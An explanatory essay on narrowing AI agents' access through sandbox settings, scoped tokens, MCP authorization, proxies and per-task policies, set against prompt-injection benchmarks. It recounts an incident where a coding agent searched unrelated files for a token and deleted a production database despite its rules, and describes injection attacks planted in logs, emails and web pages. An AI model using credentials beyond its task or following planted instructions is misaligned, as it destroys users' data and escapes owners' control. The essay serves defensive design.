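An agent in a sandbox may be unable to use its SSH key. Claude Code's sandbox sends all traffic through a proxy that checks the name of each destination. Plain `ssh` ignores the proxy and tries to connect directly, which Anthropic warns will fail even if the server is on the list of permitted hosts.

The remedy is to name the commands that may run outside the sandbox. For three requests to `ops-gate`, the settings could be:

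```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "excludedCommands": [
      "ssh ops@server status web",
      "ssh ops@server restart web",
      "ssh ops@server logs web 200"
    ]
  }
}
```

No entry has a `*`, so each matches only that exact command. The shorter entry `ssh *` would also work, but it would let the agent choose any server and any `ssh` option, with the user's full access to the local machine. The excluded commands still go through the permission rules, so the user can require approval for the restart and allow the other two.

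In Codex, a rule with the prefix `["ssh", "ops@server", "status"]` similarly fixes the server and the first word of the request, and leaves the rest to the dispatcher.

The local settings and the key then protect different machines. If the local list mistakenly lets the agent send `restart db`, `ops-gate` still refuses it. If the dispatcher has a flaw, the sandbox may keep the agent from sending the request that triggers it. The local list is also easier to change than the server's, so it can be shorter and grow only when the agent needs another request.

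A sandbox alone can't replace restrictions enforced by the server. It can limit an agent to one online service, but Claude Code's proxy filters by hostname and by default doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Requests to read a customer's record and to delete it go to the same host. Only the service that receives them, or a program that can read the traffic, can allow one and refuse the other.

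## Scoping API tokens and tool servers in the same way

Most services that agents use have no SSH login. Instead, the agent sends web requests to the service's API, the set of operations it offers to other programs. Each request carries a token, usually a long random string. Engineers call this a bearer token because anyone who bears it can use it. Unlike an SSH private key, the agent sends it over the network with every request.

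A web service can limit a token much as sshd limits a key, but its customers have to choose from the limits its developers built. With sshd, an administrator can write any command into `authorized_keys`, including one they created themselves.

### Scopes and permissions

OAuth is the usual standard for giving a program limited access to someone's account. The program sends the user to a consent screen that lists the access it wants. If the user agrees, the service issues a token, which the program includes with each request. An OAuth scope is a name, such as `files:read`, and each service decides which operations the name covers.

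A single scope often permits many actions. At Railway, which hosts customers' applications and databases, most scopes stand for a role. A program can request viewer, member or admin access to workspaces, and the user picks which workspaces to share. According to Railway's *Scopes & User Consent*, the token can then do whatever a person with that role could do.

Railway customers can also create API tokens on a settings page, without OAuth. Railway's *Public API* describes three kinds, which cover a whole account, a single workspace, or, at the narrowest, a single environment in a project, such as production or staging (a copy for testing). Customers can't choose which operations a token allows with any of the three.

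GitHub's older "classic" tokens can access every repository their owner can, which is why GitHub (2022) introduced fine-grained tokens. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains that each fine-grained token is limited to a single owner's resources and to specific permissions, and can also be limited to chosen repositories. A third-party list, *Fine-grained repository permissions*, includes 36 repository permissions, most of which can be granted as read or read-and-write. One of them, "Administration", covers both changing a repository's settings and deleting it, so an agent given this permission to change one setting can also delete the repository.

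Amazon's cloud, AWS, comes closer to a forced command. A program that requests temporary credentials for a role can attach a session policy, a list of actions and resources. The credentials then allow only what both the role and the policy allow, so the policy can narrow the role but can't widen it:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "s3:GetObject",
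    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-backups/2026-04/*"
  }]
}
```

With this policy, an agent can download the backups from April 2026 but can't change or delete them. A policy can limit other arguments only if Amazon has defined a condition for them, as it has for the maximum number of files in one listing.

### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. A tool server offers named functions, which the agent's software (the client) calls. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. Tool servers on the web should use OAuth, while those running as programs on the user's machine take their credentials from the environment.

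On the web, the client's first request carries no token. The server refuses it and can specify the scope the client needs. The client then sends the user to approve that scope and receives a token for that server only. The server must reject tokens issued for any other service, so a leaked token should be useless elsewhere.

The standard tends to widen access when the server names no scope, because the client then requests every scope the server has published. According to the protocol's security guidance, this is because a general-purpose client has too little information about each server to choose, so the user and the service make the choice. That is reasonable if the published list is short, and the guidance lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake.

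When an agent tries a tool that its token doesn't cover, the server replies with the missing scope. A client acting for a user should then request a new token that covers both the old scopes and the missing one. Access therefore tends to grow during a session, whereas an SSH key's permissions stay the same after a dispatcher refuses a request.

Clients don't always handle the extra request well. The bug report *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (February 2026) describes how Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, gave users no way to approve another scope during a session. They had to log out and repeat the whole consent process, which gave them a good reason to approve everything at the start.

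A user's consent can also become outdated. *MCP* (2026), from the login software company WorkOS, gives the example of a user who grants `admin:write` and an agent that deletes a production database three hours later. The deletion goes ahead because the token is valid and the scope is sufficient. MCP has no standard way for a server to demand fresh proof that the user is still there. This gap is real, though WorkOS sells a product to address it.

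MCP can still be as precise as a dispatcher, because a server may determine the required scope from a request's arguments, so restarting `web` and restarting `db` could need different scopes. The tool server also receives the function name and arguments, so it can check them the way `ops-gate` does, regardless of what the token allows.

| Credential | Operations | Resources | Other arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
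| SSH key with a forced command | One exact command | Fixed in the command | Fixed in the command |
| Railway API token | No choice | An account, a workspace or an environment | No limit |
| Railway OAuth token | Those of a role | Workspaces or projects the user picks | No limit |
| GitHub fine-grained token | Mostly read or write, by category | Chosen repositories | No limit |
| AWS session policy | Named actions | Named resources | Where Amazon defines a condition |
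| MCP scope | Up to the server's developer | Up to the server's developer | Up to the server's developer |

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that provides booking and customer record software to car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, posted the fullest account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

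The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, it was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch, and it tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database's files. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent a single `volumeDelete` request, and Railway's API carried it out without requiring confirmation.

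The volume held production data. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane asked the agent why it had done this. The model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken the rules it was given. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The rule it quoted is more informative. That rule forbade destructive *git* commands, and a call to Railway's API isn't one, so following the rule to the letter would not have prevented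 the deletion.

Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms that an agent found a token on the customer's machine and used it to delete a production volume, and that the API deleted the volume immediately. Customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to restore it, a feature announced the previous August in *Restore Deleted Volumes* (2025). The API had no such delay for about eight months.

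Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", with no limits by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that the token involved had the broadest scope available and that narrower ones existed, though he conceded that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Crane was therefore wrong that tokens couldn't be limited by environment, but right that they couldn't be limited by operation. Railway had no token that could only manage domains, and its documentation still lists none.

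They also differ on the backups. Crane believed the backups were deleted with the volume. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made them look unavailable, and Railway also keeps separate disaster copies at another site. The data was recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Crane posted on 27 April, three days after the deletion, that Railway's chief executive had told him so. Earlier coverage, such as heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, still describes the loss as final.

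Some details come only from Crane, including the token's original purpose, the agent's instructions and the nine seconds. The main point doesn't depend on them, because Railway agrees that the token could do far more than the work required.

### What a domain-only token would have changed

If the token had covered only domains, Railway would have refused the `volumeDelete` request, whatever the agent had guessed about staging. The existing narrower tokens might not have helped. A staging token could not have affected production, but the domains that customers use are presumably in production, as the database was. A production token would probably have allowed the agent both to manage domains and to delete the volume.

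A domain-only token would not have stopped the agent from searching for credentials. It was already looking through unrelated files, and a broader token in one of them would have led to the same result. The agent could also have taken the service offline by removing the domain that the rental companies use to reach PocketOS, although adding a domain back is much easier than recovering a database.

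It would not have corrected the wrong guess either. Some agents need to delete test volumes. If such an agent's token also covers production, the agent can still delete the wrong volume using a permission it properly holds.

Railway's main change deals with that case. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), volumes deleted through the API since 1 May can also be recovered for 48 hours. This protects volumes whichever token was used and whatever the mistake, provided someone notices in time, though the application may be down until they do.

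The tokens themselves have changed less. In *Access groups*, Railway tells customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to admin access. In the forum thread *Project-token permission for service instance configuration mutations*, a user says that some operations don't accept the narrowest token and recommends a workspace token instead. Railway's *Guardrails* describes three policies that restrict what workspace members can do, none of which covers deletion.

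In *API Token Read Only Access*, mariocodesforfun asked whether Railway had read-only tokens, and a reply explained that a token inherits its user's access. As a partial workaround, a customer could therefore invite the agent as a separate user with a lesser role and create the token from that account.

Railway now recommends that agents use its command-line program or its MCP server instead of a token stored in a file. Abdelwahab argues that the MCP server has a predefined set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". This is too optimistic. Railway lists tools that delete backups and drop database indexes. It also lists one called `railway-agent` that passes a request in ordinary language to another AI agent, so the set of actions available through the server isn't really fixed.

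Railway's MCP server marks destructive tools but relies on the client to ask the user before running them. It also rejects project tokens, the narrowest kind, because it needs a user's identity for billing and audit. An agent that connects through the command-line program uses the user's login. According to Railway's source code, that login requests admin scopes for workspaces and projects. Connecting with OAuth is better because the tokens are short-lived and the user picks the projects, but within a project the agent can still do much more than manage domains.

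### A proxy that holds the token

If a service offers only broad tokens, the customer can give the token to a proxy, a small program between the agent and the service, instead of to the agent. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends a credential proxy, which can also enforce a list of permitted addresses.

For Railway, such a list would not be enough, because the whole API has one address. The proxy has to control the operation as well, and the safest way is to copy the dispatcher's design. For a customer with three domains, the central function might be:

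```python
ADDABLE   = {"book.example.com", "fleet.example.com", "test.example.com"}
REMOVABLE = {"test.example.com"}

def plan(action, domain):
    if action == "add" and domain in ADDABLE:
        return ADD_DOMAIN, {"domain": domain, "service": SERVICE_ID}
    if action == "remove" and domain in REMOVABLE:
        return REMOVE_DOMAIN, {"id": look_up(domain)}
```

`ADD_DOMAIN` and `REMOVE_DOMAIN` are complete API queries that the administrator wrote in advance, and `look_up` finds the service's identifier for a domain. The proxy sends the domain as a separate value and never pastes it into the query, just as `ops-gate` never builds a shell command string.

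The agent can make four requests. It can add any of the three domains and remove only the test domain, so it can't take the booking site offline. Even a domain-only token would probably not restrict removal to the test domain, because that restriction depends on how this customer uses its domains.

The proxy has to run where the agent can't read the token. One convenient place is a server that the agent already reaches through a forced command. With two more cases in `ops-gate`, the agent could run `ssh ops@server domain add test.example.com`, and the token would stay in a file on the server. An MCP server on another machine would also work, but one running on the agent's own machine under the same account would give little protection, because an agent with a shell could find the token and call the API directly.

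When the agent calls a custom tool, the tool opens its own encrypted connection to the service, so no proxy has to intercept the agent's traffic. In an alternative that Anthropic describes, the agent sends ordinary API requests and a proxy intercepts them to add the credential. That proxy must decrypt the traffic, and the agent's machine must trust the proxy's certificate. Some programs also ignore proxy settings.

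However, the proxy is another program for the customer to maintain, and someone has to update its queries if the API changes. It is also worth attacking because it holds a broad token. The service's log lists every request under that one token, so the proxy needs its own log of which agent made each request.

### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that anyone holding it can restrict further without contacting the service. The design is meant to avoid the delay of passing requests through a proxy and the need to trust that proxy.

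A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a standard function that turns a key and a text into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can work back from the code to the key. The service starts with a secret key K that only it knows, and each signature then serves as the key for the next:

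```
s0 = HMAC(K,  identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "operation = add-domain")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "domain = test.example.com")
```

Suppose a developer holds the unrestricted token, which contains the identifier and `s0`. The developer adds the first caveat, computes `s1`, adds the second and computes `s2`. The agent receives the identifier, both caveats and `s2`, but not `s0` or `s1`. It can add a third caveat by using `s2` as a key. Removing the second caveat would require `s1`, which the agent can't work out from `s2`. If it deletes the caveat from the text, the signature no longer matches.

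When the agent makes a request, the service recomputes the chain from K and compares the result with the signature. It then checks every caveat against the request. A caveat can restrict the operation, the object, the time, the client's address or an argument, so a macaroon can be as exact as a forced command if the service can check those things.

A macaroon carries its own limits, whereas `authorized_keys` keeps them on the server. An SSH certificate also carries its limits, but only the certification authority can write them. A developer with a macaroon can make a narrower copy for one afternoon's work without asking anybody. However, the service has no list of these restricted copies, whereas an administrator can read `authorized_keys` to see what each key may do and can tighten a key already in use. To compensate, Birgisson and colleagues suggest very short lifetimes, down to seconds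 if necessary.

A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service. In one of the paper's examples, an abuse-detection service must approve a request first. The same method could require a person's approval before a deletion, which would fill the gap that WorkOS found in MCP.

Macaroons offer few of these benefits unless a service already supports them, since only the service that issued a macaroon can check it. Madden (2024) notes in *Macaroons* that macaroons can carry ordinary OAuth limits such as scope and expiry, but that they have no formal standard and their best-known software library is "not widely liked".

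They would have helped PocketOS only if the file had held a restricted copy and the original had been stored elsewhere. Crane would have had no reason to make a restricted copy, because by his own account he didn't know the token could do anything besides manage domains.

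## Where a fixed list works and where permitted actions still do harm

Dispatchers, permission rules and narrow tokens can all refuse an action that isn't on their list, but they do much less to stop an agent from misusing a permitted one. Whether a fixed list is enough therefore depends on which actions the owner puts on it. A domain-only token, for example, would have protected PocketOS's database but not the web address its customers rely on.

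### Conditions for a fixed list

A fixed list works when the actions are few, the owner can name them before the agent starts, each has a narrow effect, and each is acceptable at any time and in any order. The forced disk report easily meets these conditions. An agent could request it a thousand times in one night and use little more than some log space.

The condition about time and order is the easiest to overlook, because people picture an action in the situation that led them to permit it. An owner who permits "restart the web server" is probably thinking of a server that has hung, but the key permits a restart at any moment. The dispatcher could refuse restarts while the service is running, but a hung server often still counts as running, so this check would also block restarts the owner wanted. Without that check, the owner has to accept badly timed restarts along with useful ones.

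*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a security agent that comes close to meeting all the conditions. A language model reads an alert and part of the log behind it, then names an action, such as blocking a network address, and supplies the address. The model never writes a shell command. A separate program checks that the address is validly formatted and inserts it into a stored command for Linux, Windows or macOS.

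That check confirms only that the address is well formed. The address of the company's own payment provider would also pass, so a misled agent could block it and cut the company off from its payments. The designer can't list every address that might need blocking, so they have to list the ones that nobody may block, which again requires foreseeing each harm.

### Choosing from a menu

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls the strictest version of a fixed list the action-selector pattern. The model translates a request into one or more predefined actions, and ordinary software carries them out. One example is a shop's chatbot that can fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the page for changing a password. An action can also have blanks for the model to fill in, such as the order number in a database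 query.

The model reads the user's request, chooses an action and stops. It never receives the action's results, so text planted in an email or a web page can't mislead it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore describe such agents as immune to prompt injection, although a user might still paste a malicious instruction into the request.

`ops-gate`, the online shop's dispatcher, limits the agent to a fixed menu of requests but doesn't isolate it from text that strangers can write. A `logs` request returns some of that text. Web servers commonly record the address each visitor requests and the name of the visitor's browser, both of which the visitor's software supplies. Someone could therefore plant an instruction in the web log just by visiting the shop. To keep that instruction from reaching the agent, the dispatcher would have to return something too limited to contain it, such as the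 number of errors in the past hour.

The isolation makes an agent much less useful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that finds and sorts a user's files. With a fixed set of actions, whoever designs the commands has to do most of the work, and the assistant loses most of its ability to search by meaning. A customer service chatbot built this way refuses reasonable requests that its developers didn't anticipate.

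An agent that looks after a web service would lose more. It couldn't read a log and then decide whether to restart the server, and that judgement was the reason for using an agent instead of a script. Most people who set up a dispatcher will probably let the agent read the results and give up the immunity that came from not reading them. The list then has to limit a model that may be following someone else's instructions.

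### Programs that run other programs

A short list can permit almost anything if one entry is a general-purpose program. An agent allowed to run Python with any arguments can do whatever a Python program can do under that account. Shells and task runners have the same effect because they can start other programs.

Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation that a rule allowing `devbox run *` allows whatever command follows, including one that deletes files. `devbox run`, `npx` and `docker exec` all start another program inside a prepared environment, and Claude Code doesn't check the inner command separately. Anthropic recommends a rule for each inner command, such as `devbox run npm test`.

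Some programs can do more than their names suggest. `find` searches for files, but it can also delete them or start a program for each one. Claude Code treats these uses as a special case, so a rule that allows `find *` doesn't automatically approve them. A home-made dispatcher has no such special cases unless its author adds them.

Wide entries are tempting because they end approval prompts. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), a study of agents in social science, includes the settings its researchers used for Claude Code. They allowed every shell command, so the allowlist itself limited nothing, and then denied the web tools, `curl`, `wget` and access to SSH keys. The stated aim was to block all web access, which the denials alone could not do, since a few lines of Python can fetch a web page. The researchers also turned on the sandbox, which has to do most of the blocking.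 This setup seems reasonable for data analysis, where nobody can list the commands in advance.

Before adding a program to the list, the owner should check whether the agent can change what the program does by choosing its arguments or editing files it relies on. For example, an agent that can both edit and run `build.sh` can use it to run any shell command.

### The confused deputy

Even if every action on the list is narrow, the agent may carry one out for the wrong person. When someone without the authority to do something tricks a program into doing it for them, the program is called a confused deputy. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

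Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing records were lost.

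Hardy found no simple fix. Checking for the billing file's name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and banning the whole directory would block legitimate requests. The compiler had authority from two sources, its customer and Tymshare, and had no way to indicate which it was using. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants access to it. A customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and no customer had one for the billing records.

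An AI agent similarly combines its operator's credential with instructions from a user and text from whoever wrote the pages it reads. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message requests a payment, and the agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the job was only to read. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can confirm which program is calling, but it can't detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

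A check on the command has the same limit. The shell-command checker that *CARE* (2026) describes receives the command and some facts about the file system, but not the user's request or the conversation. Requiring the agent to send a reason with each command wouldn't help much, because a misled agent would send a misleading reason.

Hardy's remedy applies only partly to language models. The compiler's programmers knew which lines of code wrote the statistics and which wrote the debugging output, so they could attach the right authority to each. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that a language model doesn't separate instructions from data and treats both as text from which it predicts the next piece. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that developers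 can reduce the risk but can't remove it.

The problem is easier to fix when a user asks the agent for data that the user isn't allowed to see. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does. Nobody has planted instructions for the agent to read, and the server can prevent the disclosure by checking the employee's permissions as well as the agent's. Gitolite does something similar when it puts each person's name in the forced command for their key, which lets it check that person's permissions.

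### Checking the values as well as the tool

Many agents run without the checks that a fixed list makes possible. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build agents. All three can restrict which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the agent may use a tool with specific values, such as a particular amount and bank account. A payment to an attacker's account goes through if the account number has the right format.

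Mellafe Zuvic's alternative, ScopeGate, works much like `ops-gate`. It compares accounts with an approved list and amounts with a ceiling, and keeps both where the model can't change them. It refused all 48 prepared attacks. It also refused all 29 unauthorised requests from an attacking model that received the reason for each refusal and could try again. (An earlier version had let through an amount that was literally "not a number", because the comparison with the ceiling didn't catch it.)

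These results are good evidence for listing allowed values where someone can list them, but they don't settle whether an allowed action serves its intended purpose. A refund to a genuine customer who isn't owed one would still satisfy the approved list if the amount was below the ceiling.

Models attempt to misuse tools often enough to matter. Mellafe Zuvic reports tests of 27 models in which planted instructions presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials and the 15 flagship models in 19%. The tests ran in a sandbox, so they measured attempts rather than successful thefts. Results varied widely between models, and one flagship never attempted the action.

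### AgentDojo's tool filter

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of how well a short list of tools protects an agent. Its benchmark simulates email, calendars, Slack, travel booking and online banking. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as summarising a day's appointments, and 629 security tests, each combining one of those tasks with an attacker's instruction hidden in something the agent reads.

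One of the defences tested, the tool filter, makes the model choose its tools from the user's request alone, before it reads anything else. The software then disables the other tools. If the user asks for a summary of recent emails, the model might keep only the tool for reading email, so a planted instruction to send a message would fail.

With this filter on OpenAI's GPT-4o, attacks succeeded in 7.5% of the tests. Without a defence, 300 of 629 attacks on the same model succeeded, or 47.7%, according to Shavit's count of the published logs (*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, 2026). Debenedetti and colleagues say the filter helped so much because many of the tasks only required reading, while the attacks required writing or sending something.

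In 17% of the tests, however, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack. If attacks succeeded in those tests at the overall rate without a defence, 47.7%, and failed in all the others, the overall success rate would be about 8%, close to the 7.5% that Debenedetti and colleagues measured with the filter. This estimate is rough, because the 17% may be easier or harder to attack than the other tests. But it suggests that the filter stopped most of the attacks a list of tools could stop, and that the remaining attacks mainly used tools the agent needed for its task.

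A fixed list would probably do worse than the tool filter, which makes a new list for each task. A key's list has to cover every task the agent might receive, so an agent that summarises email in the morning and answers it in the afternoon has the sending tool all day. Debenedetti and colleagues warn of a similar problem in long sessions, where an attacker could plant an instruction to wait until a later task makes the right tool available.

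Newer tests mostly show that filters help. Shavit recalculated the filter's results on 76 of the tasks and found that attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time, compared with 45.7% without a defence. The agent completed about as many of its own tasks as it did without the filter. *VeriGrey* (2026), which describes a method for testing agents, reports that a tool filter stopped many attacks on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, and that the agent still produced a code fix every time. Five kinds of attack still worked, and *VeriGrey* calls the filter a "partial fix".

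The AgentDojo figures come from a 2024 model that was unusually easy to mislead by current standards. In Shavit's trial with the newer GPT-5.2, the agent followed the planted instruction in none of 20 runs. Twenty runs can't show that the rate is zero, because a true rate of one in ten would still produce this result about one time in eight. A model that resists planted text can also misuse a permitted action by mistake, as happened in several incidents in Anthropic's log.

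### Harmless actions that do harm together

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of `find`, which searches for files, and `mv`, which moves them. An assistant that tidies folders needs both, but if misled, it could use them to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

*AGATE* (2026) calls this a compositional attack. Each step may be legitimate, and the harm depends on the order of the steps, their arguments and who authorised what. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) adds that this can happen without an attacker, because an agent's permitted calls can add up to more access than any single rule was meant to give.

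Repeating permitted actions can be enough to do harm, as with backups. Suppose a server keeps seven backups, and an agent's key allows two routine actions, creating a backup and deleting the oldest one. If the agent does both seven times in a row, all seven backups are copies of today's data. If that data is damaged, no good copy is left.

A dispatcher like `ops-gate` can't detect such a pattern because it starts afresh for each request and consults no record of earlier ones. Reviewing sequences in advance is also much harder than reviewing single actions. The 2,007 requests that `ops-gate` accepts reduce to eleven combinations of an action and a target, which can form 121 ordered pairs and 1,331 sequences of three. A twelfth combination would add 23 pairs and 397 sequences of three.

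Requiring a fixed order of actions can also block legitimate work, which often happens in an order nobody planned. Shavit had a model write a list of permitted tools and arguments for each AgentDojo task, then checked logged runs of the older agent against those lists. Attacks would have succeeded in 5.5% of the tests. Adding rules about order reduced this to 3.3%, but raised the share of harmless tasks with at least one blocked call from 16% to 31%.

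A sequence can also span more than one credential. An agent might read customers' email addresses in a log over SSH and then post them on a website with a different tool. The SSH server records only the reading, and the website records only the posting. *AGATE* recommends checking for such sequences in the agent's own software, which handles every action the model requests but may miss what a program does after it starts.

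Knowing which actions can complete a harmful sequence helps an owner review a list. Shavit sorted AgentDojo's 69 tools into 44 that only read the user's own data, 24 that write or act on the outside world, and one that fetches web pages. Exempting the 44 reading tools from the checks did not increase the share of attacks that reached a harmful step. When Shavit also exempted the web tool, the share rose from 2.0% to 5.8%, because a request for a web page can carry data out in the address. The owner should therefore look as closely at actions that contact an outside server as at those that change something.

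### When the task needs something else

In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that AgentDojo makes short lists look better than they are. By their count, only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. They built 60 tasks that all require such a change, covering online shopping, GitHub and everyday errands. For example, a page may ask the agent to log in during a purchase, a step it could not have predicted from the user's request.

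The tool filter did badly on these tasks, reducing the number that an agent based on GPT-4o completed from 32 of 60 to 5. The filter had usually disabled a tool that seemed unnecessary at the start but turned out to be essential. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number completed fell from 36 to 1. The success rate of attacks on the GPT-4o agent also fell, from 37.8% to 4.2%, but attacks are likely to fail when an agent can hardly do anything.

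Nearly all of AgentDojo's tasks are predictable, and Li and colleagues designed all of theirs to be unpredictable, so neither benchmark represents typical work. An owner can find out how predictable a particular job is by checking how often the dispatcher refuses a request that the agent needed to make.

Debugging is probably among the least predictable tasks. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that nobody can list every error that might come up in it, and that a fixed rule for a tool can be too strict and too loose at once. Its example is a rule that an agent may send money only to a recipient the user has named. The rule blocks a legitimate payment if the recipient's details are in a document the user asked the agent to read. It also doesn't limit the amount, so text planted by an attacker could increase a payment to the right person.

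When a list blocks useful work, its owner comes under pressure to widen it. Shavit found that even lists written for a single task lacked a necessary tool in at least 15% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks. At that rate, an agent doing 20 tasks a day would be interrupted about three times.

Permanent approvals in Claude Code make it easy to widen the list of permitted commands. Approving a single line that contains several commands can add up to five rules. Anthropic limits these approvals to prompts that can show everything the new rule would allow. But a user in a hurry may not consider what the rule will permit next month, when the agent is working on something else.

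A request for more access may also be the result of a prompt injection. The agent may report that it can't finish without a certain command because of text on a web page it was reading. The person deciding whether to grant the request faces the same difficulty as the server, but can at least look at the page. If the need is real, the owner should add the narrowest action that meets it. For example, an agent that needs to know whether the disk is full should get a `disk` request that runs one fixed command, rather than access to every program that can report disk space.

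### The worst case for the online shop

David C's rule for judging how bad an attack could be is to imagine that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. For the online shop, that means imagining a stranger with the key to `ops-gate` and all 2,007 requests.

The stranger could restart the web server over and over. If each restart takes the shop offline for five seconds, 720 restarts an hour would keep it offline the whole time. Restarting the queue could do more lasting damage. If the shop's software can't safely resume a job that a restart interrupts, some orders might disappear and some customers might pay twice.

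The stranger could also copy the logs. The limit of 500 lines applies to each request, so it protects old entries but not new ones. If the web log grows by ten lines a second, a request every 50 seconds collects every new line, or 864,000 a day. The mail log probably contains customers' addresses. If the web log records links for resetting passwords, the stranger might be able to take over customers' accounts, which goes well beyond anything on the list.

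The five status checks add little, apart from confirming that the shop is down.

Misleading the agent is less convenient for an attacker than holding the key. The dispatcher sends log lines only to the agent, so the attacker needs another of the agent's tools, such as web access, to get them out. The agent also has to be running and keep following the planted instructions.

An agent can do harm without making any request. It could report that the shop is working when it is down, or tell the owner, who has the access the agent lacks, that the database is corrupt and needs to be wiped. Mellafe Zuvic acknowledges the same gap in ScopeGate, which checks tool calls but not the text that the model gives the user.

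### Does a cap on the damage suffice?

Defenders of fixed lists can reply that a list limits the damage whatever anyone's purpose is, so there is no need to judge that purpose. *PRISM* (2026), which proposes a way to remove tools that an agent doesn't need, takes this position. It aims only to reduce what an attacker can reach after a prompt injection, not to prevent the injection.

For the shop, the reply is largely right. If the dispatcher has no flaws, the stranger can't use the key to delete an order, change a price, install a program or restart the database. With an ordinary key to an administrator's account, the stranger could do all of that and erase the logs afterwards.

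But `ops-gate` limits the damage per request, not the total. How long the shop stays offline depends on how soon someone notices and withdraws the key. Limits on use would greatly reduce the total. Under the limit suggested earlier, one restart per service every ten minutes, the web server would be down for 30 seconds an hour instead of the whole hour. A limit of 5,000 lines a day from the web log would give the stranger less than 1% of the new entries. Both limits require the dispatcher to keep a small record of past requests, which makes the dispatcher a little harder to review.

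A fixed list also allows whatever harm the worst action on it can do, and it restricts only one credential. The owner therefore has to consider everything else the agent can use, especially any tool that can send out what another tool reads.

David C mentions a stricter idea from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person would get. Visitors can't be allowed to restart the shop's web server, so an agent that has just read their text in the web log shouldn't be able to restart it either. But the agent's whole job is to read the log and then decide whether to restart the server. The owner can either require a person to approve the restart or accept that visitors might occasionally cause one. Accepting that risk seems reasonable if there is a firm limit on restarts.

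The same choice would be much harder with an action that deletes data or pays out large sums. If the owner can't accept the worst case and can't narrow the action any further, the action doesn't belong on a list the agent can use unsupervised. David C suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

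## Setting permissions for each task when no fixed list will do

A per-task policy covers a single task, unlike an allowlist that covers every job the agent might get. Ordinary code enforces the policy while the task runs, then discards it.

Organisations have mostly settled for setting employees' permissions by job role because nobody could issue new ones for every task, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026). An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when someone assigns the work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers do this and tie permissions to the current task instead of to a lasting agent identity. The difficulty is turning a task written in ordinary language into rules.

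### Sending the March report

Suppose someone at the online shop tells an agent, "Send the March report to Dana." In a simplified notation, a policy for this task might be:

```
allow find_contact  when name  == "Dana"
allow find_file     when query == "March report"
allow send_email    when to    == "dana@shop.example"
                    and  file  == "/reports/march-2026.pdf"
```

The software refuses every other call. A fixed list that permits the same three tools, whatever their arguments, gives different results:

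| What the agent tries to do | Fixed list of tools | Per-task policy |
|---|---|---|
| Send the March report to Dana | Allowed | Allowed |
| Delete an email | Refused | Refused |
| Send the March report to a stranger | Allowed | Refused |
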